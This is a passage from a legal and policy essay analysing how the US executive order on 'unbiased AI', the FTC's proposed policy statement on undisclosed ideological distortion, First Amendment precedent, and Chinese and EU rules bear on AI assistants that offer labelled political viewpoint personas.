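The first requirement, truth-seeking, is that a model must be truthful when asked for facts or analysis, and must admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, is that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are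 "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The order binds the heads of federal agencies and affects developers only through their contracts with those agencies. It states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. A vendor that breaks the contract terms gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the vendor doesn't fix it, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

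Vought (2025), who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must follow the guidance for every language model they buy, except in national security systems, where it is only encouraged. They must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers.

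An agency that wants more information can ask for system prompts, details of content filters, and the results of bias tests, such as Anthropic's test using paired political prompts. It can also ask what the vendor changed to satisfy any regulator outside the US federal government. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

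Vought's guidance includes no passing score and no method for officials to tell a neutral answer from a slanted one. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Vendors can therefore comply fairly easily on paper, but they can't be sure in advance what an agency will object to.

### Would a socialist mode comply?

Suppose the Labor Department buys an assistant with a viewpoint menu that includes "Conservative" and "Socialist". An analyst picks "Socialist" and asks whether the minimum wage should rise. The assistant argues that it should, in an answer labeled "Socialist".

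The exception seems to cover this answer, because the analyst prompted the socialist judgments and can see where they come from. It would cover a conservative answer in the same way.

The requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" is more awkward, since it comes in a separate sentence with no exception of its own. It makes more sense to read the two sentences together, so that a model has to be neutral until a user tells it to take a side. A strict official might still conclude that a tool with a socialist mode isn't nonpartisan, but that reading would make the exception pointless, because an ideological judgment that a user had asked for would still break the rule. The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which suggests that it mainly targets hidden slant.

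The truth-seeking requirement also applies to modes with a political label. If the analyst asks how many jobs the last wage rise eliminated, the socialist mode has to give her the same evidence as the default mode. A mode that differs from the default only in its values should meet the requirement.

An assistant that is always conservative, as Gab advertises Arya to be, is a harder case. Its users can readily see its politics, but it is difficult to call it a nonpartisan tool, and an agency could reasonably refuse to buy it. An assistant that secretly favours one party would clearly fail if its developer intended the slant. If the slant accidentally came from the training data, the ban on intentional encoding wouldn't apply, though an official could still complain that the model wasn't neutral.

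The conservative and socialist modes therefore have the same formal status, but a developer would probably worry more about the socialist one. The order gives DEI as its only example of a dogma and lists critical race theory and systemic racism among the concepts it objects to. Vought's restatement of the principle omits the words "such as DEI". According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump said that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models and urged companies to reject "poisonous Marxism".

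A company could avoid the question by leaving the menu of personas out of the version it sells to agencies, at least if they are only prompts.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces American consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort answers "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives". The statement would apply to assistants sold to the public as well as to the government. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0. Trump had ordered the FTC in December 2025 to address state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of their models.

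The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) explains that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that affects their decisions about a product.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC's argument begins with the claim that AI companies have promised, explicitly or by implication, the best answers the technology can reasonably give. The commission quotes marketing slogans such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers". It also argues that the product itself implies such a promise, because people use AI systems to solve problems and distorted answers don't help them do that. It cites one developer's finding that, more than 90% of the time, people accept answers without checking them.

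The FTC concludes from this that users reasonably expect accuracy unless told otherwise, so a company that deliberately steers answers towards another goal is likely to be deceiving them. The commission's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses could also count as deception.

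The developer's motive makes no difference, whether it wants profit, wants to influence public opinion, or is obeying a state law such as Colorado's, which makes AI companies liable for some discriminatory outcomes. However, Inside Privacy (2026) notes that the FTC is generally not concerned about hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits.

The proposal seems to define "ideological objective" mostly by example, so some cases are much clearer than others. A company that trained its assistant to hide evidence of job losses because its staff favoured higher wages would fit the description. It is less clear how the FTC would treat an assistant that always gives the case for higher wages first because the people who rated its answers preferred that order, which is no more or less accurate than the reverse.

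A company can avoid deceiving users by disclosing, clearly and repeatedly, that its system puts certain goals ahead of the ones they would otherwise assume. A line in the terms of service isn't enough, and the notice has to be more prominent the further the product departs from what users normally expect. The FTC provides no model wording.

Under this theory, a labelled menu is the least risky of the three offers, because a user who picks "Socialist" has set the objective herself and a label on every answer reminds her of it. An openly conservative assistant is also fairly safe as long as its maker doesn't advertise it as objective. An assistant sold as neutral is riskier, because its maker has made the promise that the FTC wants to enforce. The retuning of Grok in 2025 may be the best real example, although Musk announced some of the changes himself, so a court might not call them undisclosed.

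A month after comments closed on July 31, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date, and there has been no sign of a final version since. BCLP (2026), also a law firm, says a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. Even after adopting the statement, the FTC would still have to bring a case against a particular company and persuade a court.

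### What the critics object to

Civil liberties groups and free-market think tanks both criticized the proposal. The civil liberties groups say the FTC should punish false advertising, but much of the dispute is over whether AI companies ever made the promise that the FTC attributes to them.

Sayyed (2026) objects that the FTC combined different companies' marketing into a single promise and attributed it to the whole industry. Under earlier rulings, including one about Kraft's advertising, the FTC needs evidence of how consumers understand an advert unless the implied claim is reasonably clear from the advert itself. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) add in a joint comment that promising "unfiltered answers" from Grok is different from promising a "safe, accurate, and secure" Claude, and that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data. This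 lack of evidence looks like a serious weakness in the proposal, though the FTC could fix it by commissioning a survey.

The FTC's draft describes truth and accuracy as "in many cases implicit objectives" of a request (quoted in TechFreedom, 2026). This wording allows for exceptions, presumably including a student's request for a one-sided debate speech.

The three groups also argue that developers have no unaltered model to return to, because post-training always involves choices about what a good answer is. They are right, and so no model could comply with a rule that required it to be free of values. The argument is a weaker objection to a rule against secrecy, because a company can be truthful about choices it couldn't avoid.

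The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) worries that the disclosure rule's open-ended standard would give the FTC a lot of discretion over editorial decisions. The joint comment goes further and calls the notice a forced profession of belief, in which a company announces that it has put ideology above accuracy. It favors requiring plain facts instead, such as the system prompt, and cites a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. Disclosing the system prompt would work well for a persona made from a prompt, since users could read nearly everything that makes it socialist, but it would reveal much less about a persona made by fine-tuning.

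In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, Purnell and Thierer (2026), writing for a free-market think tank, share the FTC's dislike of state AI laws. The Cato Institute takes a similar position. But Purnell and Thierer think the FTC is repeating Colorado's mistake. To enforce the FTC's policy, officials would have to compare a company's stated ideology with what its model writes. For example, a federal agency might end up deciding whether a socialist persona was socialist enough.

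They compare assistants to video games, which can have political themes without a warning on the box. Players learn about those themes from reviews, and users can learn about a chatbot's bias from published tests such as the *Washington Post*'s. The comparison is only partly convincing, because such tests can contradict each other, as they did over Arya.

*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the national security think tank FDD, supports the FTC. It argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. Users can't inspect a model's training, so reviews and competition may not protect them from an undisclosed slant.

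### Can the government require neutrality?

A law that required every assistant to be politically neutral would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects private speakers from the government. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. In *Hurley* (1995), it let parade organisers exclude a group whose message they didn't want to carry. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned state laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts, the majority wrote that it is not the government's job to decide "the right balance of private expression".

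The government can't demand balance in a newspaper's pages. The ACLU argues that an AI assistant's answers are similar in the relevant way, because the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec about what ChatGPT should refuse and which sources it should trust are editorial decisions. If so, the government can't demand balance from assistants either, and the Constitution protects an openly socialist assistant, an openly conservative one, and a company's decision to offer neither.

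The legal scholar Eugene Volokh puts more weight on users. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), he, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson were inclined to think that the First Amendment covers what AI systems write. They reasoned that a program has no rights, but its creators may have some, and its users have a right to receive information and to speak with the program's help. This reasoning suits a menu of political viewpoints especially well, because a user who reads the socialist answer has asked for it. The Supreme Court had already protected video games, whose content also depends on what the player does, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

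Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects an AI assistant's output. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court sent the cases back to lower courts and left open the question of feeds that respond only to users' online behavior. An assistant that quietly mirrors each user's politics resembles those feeds more than a newspaper, so its maker might have a weaker claim to be an editor. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a choice that a company leaves to an AI model still expresses any person's view. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Other federal judges have protected political satire and similar material that people made with AI, but those cases concerned the people who published it.

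Defenders of the administration's policies can reply that buying a product and policing its advertising are different from regulating speech. This is a good defense of the executive order. A department may tell its own staff to write neutral briefings on the minimum wage, and it can ask the same of software it pays for. Even the three groups that oppose the FTC's proposal accept that the order may well be permissible for models the government buys.

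The government's freedom as a buyer has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't require private groups to adopt its view on prostitution to receive funding for work against HIV. By analogy, an agency could insist on a neutral assistant for its own use, but it would have a much weaker legal case for refusing a neutral model on the grounds that the developer also sold a socialist persona to the public.

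The reply works less well for the FTC's proposal. The government can act against a company that sells an assistant as neutral while training it to favour one party, because false advertising has no constitutional protection. But as the joint comment argues, the normal remedy is to stop making the claim, so the company could keep the slant and drop the word "neutral". If the FTC has inferred the promise from the nature of chatbots, the company has no claim to withdraw and can only change the answers or publish a warning.

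Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A label that reads "Answer from the socialist persona" probably meets that test, but a notice that a company has put ideology ahead of accuracy probably doesn't, since the company may believe its answers are accurate.

### China and the European Union

China's rules directly limit the political positions an AI assistant can express. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and they ban content that incites people to overthrow the political system or undermines national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test their models, which should refuse at least 95% of the questions meant to be refused and at most 5% of those meant to be answered, so a developer can't comply by avoiding politics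 altogether.

A Chinese company could presumably offer personas that disagree about wages, but it couldn't offer one that argues for ending the Communist Party's rule. The measures don't apply to a model that somebody downloads and runs abroad, but that model has still been trained to comply with them.

The European Union has no general rule that an assistant must be neutral, and its AI Act doesn't forbid political personas. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and it prohibits manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. A party's chatbot that urges people to vote for the party could fall into that class, but a persona that explains how a trade unionist sees the minimum wage probably wouldn't.

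European law also forbids expressing some positions that American law protects. Several EU member states criminalize Holocaust denial, for example, so a far-right persona would need tighter limits in Germany than in the United States. Purnell and Thierer regard European rules on hate speech as overzealous, and think the FTC would undermine American criticism of those rules if it policed ideology at home.

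### Does the law discourage political versions?

No American federal rule described here forbids a company from offering political viewpoints. Both the executive order and the FTC's proposal treat a slant that users can see more leniently than a hidden one, which slightly favours labelled personas over an assistant presented as neutral that has an undisclosed lean. But neither requires companies to offer a choice of viewpoints, and a company that wants to avoid trouble can promise less.

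Legal uncertainty deters developers from offering a range of political positions. Steptoe finds that the FTC's proposal gives relatively little guidance on which disclosures would be enough, and the International Center for Law & Economics also wants the commission to be clearer about how it would use its powers. A company's lawyers could tell it that a labelled socialist mode is probably legal and still advise against it, because an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. The joint comment warns that vague rules also make it easier for officials to pressure companies without bringing a case.

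This risk is greater for some companies and viewpoints than for others. A small developer with no federal customers can disregard the purchasing rules, but the big companies that could offer a menu of personas to hundreds of millions of people also want government contracts. A persona that argued for DEI would now attract more official attention than a libertarian one. The reverse could be true under another administration, so a company that plans years ahead has to consider both possibilities.

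But the law can't explain most of the industry's caution. When Trump issued his order, more than two years after OpenAI promised customisation, ChatGPT still had no menu of political viewpoints. The legal doubts came later and probably reinforced a reluctance companies already had. The FTC could remove much of the doubt by stating in its final version that a clear label is enough when the user has chosen the viewpoint.
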